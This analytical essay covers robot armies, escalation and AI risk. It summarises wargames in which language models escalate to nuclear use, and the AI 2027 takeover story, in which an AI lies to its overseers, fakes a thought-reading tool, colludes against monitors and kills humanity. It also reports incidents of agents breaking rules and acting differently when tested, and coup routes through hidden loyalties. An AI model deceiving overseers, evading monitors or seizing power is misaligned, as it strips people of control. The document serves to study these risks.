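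Losing a machine is also easier to accept than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off because, he said, killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. That argument would have been much harder to make if the aircraft had carried Americans. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash, and Washington did not respond with force. CNAS describes uncrewed systems as a possible stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because they let states confront each other without killing anyone.

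The overall risk of war depends on how many incidents there are and how likely each one is to lead to war. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one led to war, the risk would rise by half. If the number of incidents rose by only half and the chance still halved, the risk would fall by a quarter. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect.

The Iranian case is less reassuring than it first appears, because Trump approved the strikes before changing his mind. It also involved only one aircraft. A country that lost half of its robot army in an afternoon might have few other forces to defend its territory, so it could not treat the loss as minor just because nobody had died.

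Removing crews may also weaken deterrence, because an attacker may think that destroying machines is less likely to start a war than killing soldiers. The evidence is mixed. Wong and colleagues found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not make a promise to defend an ally look weaker.

### False warnings and the dead hand

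On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, but if he had reported a real attack, he might have persuaded Soviet leaders to launch theirs.

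Software that assesses warnings of an attack could be dangerous even if it doesn't control any missiles. It might report an attack with high confidence, officers might pass on the report because they had no time to check it, and a leader might then have ten minutes to decide. Horowitz accepts that automated warning could in theory be faster and more reliable, but he also warns that it lacks human judgement and could increase false alarms, according to NTI.

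How much anyone should believe a warning system's alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, as well as on the system's accuracy. This is true even of a system that detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 1,000.

| Chance of a real attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

In peacetime, an officer who dismissed every alarm from a nuclear early-warning system would nearly always be right. If that system malfunctioned during a battle between drone fleets, the false alarm would be far more convincing. The battle might even cause the alarm, since swarms could attack the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on, as Altmann and Sauer point out.

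The Soviet Union also automated part of its retaliation. Its leaders feared that a strike on Moscow would kill everyone who could order a response, so in the mid-1980s they introduced Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand". By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors and radiation, and check whether it could still contact the military high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

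A dead hand can arguably make a false alarm less dangerous, because a leader who is sure retaliation will happen anyway can wait to see whether the missiles are real. But the system could be disastrous if a nuclear accident coincided with a communications failure. It also gives a rival no extra reason to hold back if the rival doesn't know about it, and the Soviet Union kept its own dead hand, Perimeter, secret.

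Horowitz, like Goldstein and Salib, expects countries to be more inclined to automate their nuclear forces when their ability to retaliate is in doubt. Such countries might also hope to frighten their rivals by automating. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more believable because it reduces human control.

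### Language models in simulated crises

No two large autonomous forces have faced each other in a real crisis, so much of the recent evidence comes from games in which language models play governments. In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put a language model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to nuclear strikes. Some games began peacefully, and others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

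All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date.

A few extra words in the instructions can greatly change such results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model called Mistral, playing ten games under each condition. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 when they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, and to 3.33 when they made its answers less random. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their result also means that a careless or aggressive instruction might make a model escalate more.

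In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to language models. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

Payne then tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intended action before choosing its actual one, which could be different.

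In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones meant for battlefield targets. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline. It used them 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline, where it lost every match against the other models, and every time in games with one, where it won three-quarters of its matches. A military that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have greatly overestimated its caution.

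The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew about the change. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move, but its opponent couldn't know that. This is a good illustration of the danger of misread signals, although Payne decided how common the accidents would be.

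Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

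The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect real strategy.

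Repetition explains part of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, which is half the rate Payne found. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the rivalry that builds up over a game, the options on offer or the pressure to win.

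League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that pressure to win drives escalation. In their games, two AI-played nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran only a few games of each kind and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to find out which one did.

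None of these studies tests how drones would behave. The software that steers a swarm is usually much simpler and faster than a language model, and a game played in turns can't show what happens when one side reacts in a tenth of a second. The studies are more relevant to AI that advises commanders. Even in that role, a model may repeat history instead of responding to the current situation. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

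Simulations can show ways a crisis could go wrong and which instructions make that more likely. Researchers can't use them to estimate the probability of a real war, because they would need real cases to check the results against, and there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

### Ten minutes in a contested strait

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes an exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030. In the scenario, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines, and the United States and China both deployed large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. The invented example below uses a similar setting to show what difference human approval could make.

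States A and B each have 200 armed drones in a strait that both claim. A's software mistakes sunlight on a wave for a missile launch from one of B's drone boats, 18 kilometres away. Both sides' missiles travel at about 300 metres per second, so a real one would arrive in about a minute.

| Time | People approve each attack | Software may attack by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A's software reports a launch, turns its drones away and asks an operator for permission to fire | A's software reports a launch |
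| 1 second | A's operator starts reading the alert | A's drones fire at B's boat. **Restraint is lost here.** |
| 10 seconds | B's software notices the sudden turn and alerts its own operator | B's software correctly detects incoming missiles and fires at the nearest of A's drones |
| 1 minute | No missile has arrived, so A's operator cancels the alert | B's boat sinks, and both fleets fire faster to avoid losing the drones they have left |
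| 90 seconds | B's operator sees A's drones moving away and does nothing | B's software traces A's control signals to a crewed ship 45 kilometres away and launches a missile at it |
| 3 minutes | B's commander calls A's commander by radio | A's commander orders a halt, but jamming keeps the order from half the drones |
| 4 minutes | A's commander explains the false alarm | B's missile hits the ship and kills 30 sailors |
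| 10 minutes | Both fleets have moved back | A's president is deciding whether to bomb B's missile bases |

Without human approval, A's drones fire after one second, in response to a sign that nobody has checked. B's software then responds to a real attack, as it probably would have even if it had worked perfectly. For the next minute and a half the two sides lose only machines, so their governments might still treat the battle as a more expensive version of the Iranian incident. That becomes much harder once B launches its missile at a crewed ship. By the time A's commander first tries to stop the fighting, the missile has been in the air for a minute and a half.

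Afterwards, each government may believe that the other started the fighting, because A's records show a launch by B and B's records show that A fired first.

In the first version, asking the operator for permission made A wait a minute, long enough for it to become clear that there was no missile, so the operator did not need to be especially wise. If the boats had been only three kilometres apart, a real missile would have arrived in ten seconds, too soon for the operator to check anything. Waiting would also have been a mistake if the launch had been real, because A would probably have lost at least one drone before firing back.

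### Ways to slow escalation, and what they cost

The simplest way to give operators more time is to keep the fleets farther apart. In the example, every extra 18 kilometres adds a minute. CNAS recommends defining possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems. But a fleet that keeps its distance can't easily stop a landing or protect fishing boats, so the more cautious side may give up the strait.

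Another option is to let drones shoot down incoming missiles by themselves but require approval to attack whatever launched them. This would have ended the crisis in the strait immediately, because there was no missile to shoot at. But a real attacker can keep firing while the defender waits for permission. If the defences stop 90 per cent of missiles and the attacker's boat carries eight, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

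A military could also forbid its software to attack crewed ships or anything connected with nuclear weapons without human approval. In the example, this would have saved the sailors and limited the battle to machines. An enemy that learned of the rule would probably put its control equipment on crewed ships to protect it from the drones. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between the leading military powers to exclude certain targets or keep swarms apart. They doubt that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the resulting loss of military capability.

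Drones could also stop firing automatically after a certain number of shots, much as stock exchanges automatically halt trading. This works well if both sides stop. If only one does, its enemy can use cheap decoys to trigger the pause and then attack during it. When the first salvo can destroy half a fleet, a side that pauses for even 30 seconds could lose the battle.

Better communication has fewer drawbacks in peacetime than in combat. CNAS recommends agreed radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed systems, a signal that a state has lost control of one, and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who wrote the report, told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by adopting such rules alone, since it would probably program its drones to follow them anyway. But a drone that broadcasts its position in combat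 is easier to hit, so CNAS would let either side suspend most of the rules at any time. It also accepts that states might set them aside in a full-blown crisis.

A headquarters that uses AI for advice could ask it the same question several times and show commanders all the answers. It could also tell the model to consider de-escalation, as Elbaum and Panter did. Repeating a question takes little time, but a cautious adviser may be easy to exploit. In Payne's open-ended games, the other models escalated because GPT-5.2 predictably held back.

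Nuclear warning needs the most caution. A government could refuse to act on an alarm until a second, independent kind of sensor confirmed it. If each kind gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and they shared no faults, both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days. But confirmation takes time, and a ballistic missile may arrive within 10 to 30 minutes. A country with a secure second-strike capability can wait, but one that relies on a few launchers its rival can find may feel it has to act on the first alarm.

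## Whom a robot army would obey

A government could lose control of a robot army if the AI running it pursued its own goals, or if the AI obeyed a person or faction with no right to command it. Better alignment helps prevent an AI takeover but could make a human takeover easier. Human soldiers may refuse a general's order to arrest the legislature, but an AI that reliably does what its commander wants would carry out the order unless its designers had trained it to refuse.

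### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known story of an AI taking over through a military build-up is one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models design their own successors. By late 2027 one model, Agent-4, has developed unintended goals, roughly to do research and gain resources. Researchers find signs that it has been lying to them. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes six to four to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

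Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 it convinces American generals that China is using AI to build new drones, missiles and interceptors and to prepare for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can counter China's, and the generals overcome their reluctance to take humans out of the loop. In Beijing, China's leading AI, which also has its own goals, makes the same argument about the United States, and each country's build-up helps make the warnings about it true.

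Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive most regulations. At first the AI directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race. As the central term, the AIs propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both and work for the good of both nations. International monitors watch the United States replace the chips that ran Agent-5. But the real bargain is between the two AIs, which did not want to fight each other, and Consensus-1 inherits both AIs' goals. By mid-2030 people are in the way of its factories, so it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

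The story is a warning about arms control as well as arms racing, because the monitors could confirm that Consensus-1 had replaced Agent-5 but could not determine the new system's goals.

### What the story assumes

This plot depends less on robots than on several assumptions about AI, including that Agent-4 develops long-term goals and hides them from people who are looking for them. Agent-5 later builds a fake tool for reading AI models' thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

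OpenBrain also relies on its own models to monitor Agent-5. The older models are too weak to understand what it is doing, and Agent-4 is colluding with it. A government that used another company's AI as a monitor might have caught the deception, although that AI could be misaligned too.

The last large assumption is that the American and Chinese AIs can make a bargain and trust each other to keep it. States often fail at this because of the commitment problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that superintelligence would make new methods of coordination possible. If it didn't, one AI might expose the other, or the two might fight.

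The ending of this story depends heavily on things other than drones. The goals have to arise, they have to stay hidden, one company has to supply everything, and the AIs have to be able to make a deal. If each of these four things had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the whole story would have about a 24 per cent chance. They aren't independent, since a very capable AI would find it easier both to hide its goals and to bargain. A takeover could also happen in some way that didn't need all four.

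*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts and comments on a July 2025 reply by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin objects that in AI 2027 the leading AI becomes able to remake the planet while everyone else's defences barely improve. A civilisation that has cured most diseases could presumably also filter its air, disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light and detect new infections early, which would make a silent plague much harder to spread. He also doubts that one AI would control all the armed forces. Even within the United States, local forces might run on different systems, and other countries would have their own.

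Defenders of the scenario answered that all the country's AI-run police forces together would probably be no match for its AI-run army. They agreed that the United States could organise its build-up to stay safe even if every OpenBrain model turned out to be misaligned, but they didn't expect it to. The precautions would slow it in the race with China, officials would already have decided in 2027 that the models were safe, and the AI would lobby better than anyone who opposed it. The same AIs would also design the air filters and disease detectors, and could leave flaws in them.

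These replies are convincing within the scenario, because by 2028 one AI advises the generals, designs the weapons and checks its own work. Buterin's case is stronger as an argument against giving one AI all those roles. If several independent developers supplied a country's army, police and hospitals, a hostile AI would first have to defeat or recruit the other developers' systems. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a government in a hurry would pay to keep several independent suppliers.

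### Whether a misaligned superintelligence would need an army

In *AI 2027* a plague does most of the killing, so Consensus-1 might have managed with far fewer armed drones. Rendall and colleagues describe other ways a misaligned superintelligence could gain power, such as spreading copies of itself through the internet, persuading people not to switch it off, or hacking critical systems for bargaining leverage. They also quote a suggestion that it could send its code and detailed engineering instructions to a foreign government with little to lose, promising to help that government dominate the world. In that case a country that had renounced robot armies might still face one.

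Even so, robots affect the timing of a coup. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt one, but it waits. People could probably still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and more physical power. An AI that killed everyone at that point would also have nobody to run the power stations that supply its data centres, work that robots can do by 2030.

Civilian robots would remove that dependence just as well as military ones. A country with no armed drones but a hundred million robots working as builders, electricians and miners would give a misaligned AI most of what it lacked. On this reasoning, the automated economy adds more to the danger than the army does, and banning autonomous weapons would do little to reduce it.

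How much a robot army adds to the risk of a takeover also depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose the AI would have a 50 per cent chance of taking over without the army and a 97 per cent chance with it. A reckless AI that would try at even odds is dangerous either way, and the army roughly doubles its chance of success. A cautious AI, such as Agent-5, would wait unless it was 95 per cent sure of success, so it would try only with the army, and would then almost certainly win.

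A robot army lowers the level of ability at which a misaligned AI becomes deadly, so it matters most if the AI is less than superintelligent. An AI that could coordinate a million drones might be unable to design a plague or outwit a good security team. If it had bad goals, it would cause expensive trouble without weapons, but it could cause a catastrophe if it commanded the drones.

Rendall and colleagues describe another danger, similar to the fear of surprise attack between nuclear states. People who suspect that an AI is about to get the upper hand have a reason to shut it down, and an AI that expects this has a reason to act first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. A government could shut down a chatbot fairly easily, but with a rival watching for weakness, it might wait too long to shut down the system that commands most of its weapons.

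### What AI agents did in 2026

There is now evidence that AI agents exceed their instructions, though it comes from software rather than weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 incident reports from OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR, a group that tests AI models. They conclude that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules meant to constrain them because doing so earns a reward. The most advanced models can also often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

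This is weak evidence that an AI will form a secret long-term plan, as Agent-4 does, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no goal beyond that task. It is better evidence that an armed system might treat a limit on its mission as another obstacle. A swarm ordered to destroy an air-defence battery by dawn might follow the battery across a border, or disregard a recall because returning would count as failure.

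The comparison is loose for most drones flying in 2026, because their software recognises images and steers but can't work out how to get around a rule. The incidents are more relevant to the AI agents that militaries are starting to use in headquarters. A planning agent might drop a restriction from a plan because the plan scored better in simulation without it, and a tired officer might not notice.

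In a large robot army, even rare lapses would happen often. If agents exceeded their instructions once in 10,000 missions, a million machines each carrying out one mission a day would produce about 100 lapses daily. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing, which should catch many such faults beforehand. But a model that can distinguish tests from combat might pass every test and still behave differently in a war.

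### An army that cannot mutiny

If engineers solve all of this, the robots will do exactly what their commander wants. Aschenbrenner points out that a single leader could then control an entire robotic army and police force without having to worry about mutiny or revolt. He is writing about dictators, and he uses the point to argue that democracies must reach superintelligence first. But the robots would obey an elected president who refused to leave office just as readily.

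Human soldiers are an imperfect check on such a leader. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Two years earlier the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and found other commanders, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square.

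*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Even an imperfect check has been valuable, because anyone planning a coup has to recruit people, any of whom might refuse or talk. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

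Twenty robot units that run the same model are more like one officer than 20. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to join the plot, there is a 90 per cent chance that all 20 units join. Making the model much more scrupulous helps less than it would with people. Even if the model has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole force obeys. If 20 equally scrupulous people decided independently, the chance that all of them obeyed would be practically zero.

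A plotter with a private copy of the model could also test arguments on it in advance. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader with enough computing power might search for an argument that persuades military AI to support a coup. If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of working, trying 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. A plotter could not run the same search on a human general, who would probably report the plot after the first few arguments.

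A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. These worked because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. A few hundred obedient robots in the capital might be enough if everyone else hesitated.

Robots could also be better than soldiers in some ways. They don't take bribes, and they have no families for the secret police to threaten, so a robot army that reliably refused illegal orders might be harder to corrupt than a human one. Its behavior would then depend on who wrote its instructions and whether anyone could change them.

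### How a small group could gain control

The most open method is to build robots that obey one leader. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a country is buying robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state is legally commander-in-chief, so a demand that the robots follow his orders sounds reasonable. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. Nobody has to be planning a coup at this stage, but the same leader or a successor could later discover that the robots will obey an illegal order.

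Hidden loyalty is harder to arrange but harder to stop. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them, although the deception is still fairly crude. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive whose company has replaced its engineers with AI that answers to him. He tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation makes its successors loyal to him too. Years later, a military buys drones designed by one of those successors, and by then a careful inspection of the drones may be too late.

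Alignment research would help to prevent this. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain slows down and builds models whose reasoning people can read, which makes it much harder for anyone to plant a secret loyalty. But if the AI follows human orders, somebody still has to decide which humans it obeys. OpenBrain's written rules are vague and seem to put the company's leaders at the top. The committee responds by requiring all its members to approve any change to those rules and by letting each of them read everyone else's conversations with the AI. This protects the members from one another but still leaves between ten and twenty people in charge of a superintelligence.

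A group could also seize power by having sole access to the most capable AI, even in a country with an ordinary army. The group might use the AI to design weapons and build them secretly in automated factories, where no workers could reveal the plan. If the army did have robots, the group might hack many of them at once, especially if they shared software and therefore its flaws. Another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios would also work with human soldiers. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded.

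Access could become this concentrated without anyone plotting it. Training the best models keeps getting more expensive, a company whose AI does its research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge rival projects for security. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and all their scenarios require AI much more capable than the models of 2025. Open loyalty to one leader still looks like the most likely route to trouble, because it would take only a hurried government and a badly written instruction, with no secret engineering.

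The human and AI dangers could also occur together. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI might help them take power and then push them aside.

### An order whose legality is in dispute

The most natural safeguard is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals but have no built-in commitment to the law. It argues that a government staffed by henchmen could break the law much more easily than one staffed by people.

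American soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could protect a president who ordered Seal Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Ghiotto (2025) replies that immunity for the president doesn't make the order lawful, and argues that the military should be the final check. In Lawfare, the *Law-Following AI* team apply the same example to machines. AI henchmen wouldn't fear punishment as a commando would, so a president could expect less resistance from them.

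An order to murder a rival is an easy case, because almost everyone agrees it is illegal. A real coup would probably come with a legal argument. Suppose that after a close election the president says armed groups are about to attack the legislature, and orders 5,000 robots to seal off the building. Government lawyers cite an emergency law that lets the president use troops against a rebellion. The legislature's leaders say there is no rebellion, and a lower court orders the robots to withdraw. The government appeals to the supreme court, which will rule in two days, but the legislature has to certify the election result tomorrow.

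Telling the robots to follow the law doesn't settle what they should do. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) gives three reasons why the laws of war are hard for machines to follow, and all three apply here: legal rules come in many kinds, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. The robots would have to weigh an emergency law against a court order, decide what counts as a rebellion, and judge whether reports about armed groups are true, even though those reports may come from the president's staff.

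Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for an AI to handle unclear rules, and find a danger in each. It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but the writers might have had secret intentions. It could predict what an official body, such as a court, would decide. But if every robot deferred to the court, the judges could stage a coup by baselessly declaring the court to be the government, a ruling that human soldiers would ignore. Or the AI could interpret the text itself, but it might accept a loophole that no officer would take seriously.

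Another approach is to ask which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the chance that the order is lawful, *U* the harm from obeying an unlawful order and *R* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Obeying has a lower expected harm than refusing only when *p* is greater than *U*/(*U* + *R*).

| Harm from wrongly obeying, compared with wrongly refusing | How sure the robots should be before they obey |
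|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times as great | 83% |
| 20 times as great | 95% |
| 100 times as great | 99% |

Refusing the order at the legislature would do limited harm, because human police could protect the building while the court decides, whereas obeying might end an elected government. Since the lawyers and a court openly disagree, nobody could be 95 per cent sure that the order was lawful, so the robots should stay where they are. Requiring that much certainty would be disastrous during an invasion, when a day's delay could lose the war. An enemy, or a single stubborn judge, could stop the army just by raising a legal doubt. The threshold therefore has to depend on the mission, and a president who wanted the lower threshold would describe the protesters as foreign agents.

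Faster legal advice would help only if it were independent. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers* argues that human legal advisers will struggle to keep up with autonomous weapons and proposes using AI in their work. That makes sense for checking thousands of targets a day. In the dispute over the legislature, an AI lawyer working for the president's department would probably repeat the department's opinion, and two days is plenty of time for human judges.

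Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a simpler rule, under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on the country's own citizens and human troops would deal with any domestic rebellion. As written, the rule would not cover this case, since robots can seal off a building without firing. Banning any deployment of them against citizens at home would cover it, and the president would then need soldiers, who could refuse. The suggested rule makes an exception for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems inside the country. Someone other than the president would have to decide when that exception applied.

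Dividing command is another way to restore the possibility of human refusal. Each officer could control a small group of robots, or several officials could have to approve any order to a large one, perhaps with a court able to veto it. If five officials must all agree to the operation and each has a 30 per cent chance of saying yes, the chance of approval is about 0.2 per cent. But if the president can dismiss anyone who says no, the protection lasts only until loyal replacements are in office. Officials would need fixed terms, or the legislature would have to approve their removal. Splitting the robots into small groups is less reliable, since one willing officer might control enough of them to block the doors.

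Divided command is also slow, so advocates of machine-speed warfare would object to it. The delay would be intolerable in missile defence but matters much less for an operation in the country's own capital. A military could therefore require several approvals for operations in the capital and allow fast decisions against incoming missiles.

An independent audit would be good at finding a hidden loyalty if the auditors could examine the model and its training data. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a secret objective. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. But an audit would pass a robot with an open loyalty, such as one that believes the president's lawyers because its official instructions tell it to. To address this, the auditors would have to test how the robots respond to disputed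 orders and show the results to the legislature, which could then demand changes before any crisis. The auditors might have to keep the details secret, because they would also show a plotter which arguments worked.

Buying robots from several suppliers makes it less likely that the whole army would obey an unlawful order. If three suppliers' models each had a 10 per cent chance of obeying, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three obeyed would be 0.1 per cent. But the chance that at least one obeyed would rise from 10 to 27 per cent, and a third of the robots might be enough to seal off the legislature. The benefit also disappears if the suppliers all used the same company's AI to design their products, which is why Davidson and colleagues want several AI developers as well as several manufacturers.

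The coup may succeed if the other two-thirds of the robots merely stay in their barracks. They could instead try to stop it, but then the government would own weapons that decide for themselves when to fight its other weapons, and a mistaken or misaligned system could start a civil war. It seems safer to let machines refuse an order and alert people outside the chain of command, and to leave any resistance to humans. Davidson and colleagues would add remote off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement. Officials from more than one branch of government should hold them, because a president who controlled them alone could switch off only the robots that refused.

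A robot that obeyed the law perfectly could still carry out a cruel order, because cruel orders can be legal. *Programmed to Obey* (Shereshevsky and Shany, 2025) uses this limit to argue against autonomous weapons. On 9 November 1989, huge crowds gathered at a checkpoint in the Berlin Wall after a confused announcement that East Germans could travel. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge, opened the gate even though he had no orders to do so and the law supported keeping it shut. A law-following robot would probably have waited for confirmation.

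## How building robot armies is weighed against making AI safe

A robot army that ignores its orders is useless to its owner, so any government that builds one has its own reasons to pay for safer AI. But work on weapons and work on safety compete for the same time, computing power, skilled people and political attention. Most writers on this trade-off discuss the race to AGI more than robots. Their arguments still apply, because the more ambitious kinds of robot army depend on AGI.

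### What the two aims compete for

Time is the scarcest resource for making AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is current for half as long, so safety researchers who would have had a year to study a model and use it in their research have six months. They also have fewer colleagues, because a racing country assigns most of its human and AI workers to making models more capable.

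Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models to study, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. The paper accepts this may be true, but argues that what matters is how much safety work people finish before AI reaches each new level. Its answer is convincing as long as researchers have something useful to do with the extra time. If they had an extra year with a model but ran out of good experiments after three months, the other nine months would be worth little.

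Promises to set aside computing power for AI safety can be broken. OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. According to *Against racing to AGI*, it reportedly broke that commitment, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

The same officials also have to think about both problems. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, advised a US Senate subcommittee that the government should look for possible routes to a "wonder weapon" and have plans ready in case people lost control of an AI system or China got ahead. These tasks are compatible, but an office has to divide its experts among them.

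Military AI work and safety work overlap most in testing and security. A stolen model gives a rival the owner's technology and puts a dangerous system under less careful control. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers.

Rivals can also share an interest in safety. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Alignment methods would be harder to share than these locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful, because a method that makes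 a swarm follow orders more reliably also makes it a better weapon.

*Against racing to AGI* lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and even perfect alignment would by itself remove only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. An aligned AGI could still help a small group seize power, or frighten a rival into attacking. Rapid change could overwhelm a society's institutions one after another. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems that did what each user asked, because anyone who refused would fall behind.

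### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can slow down for safety. He thinks developers may have to stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A six-month pause would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

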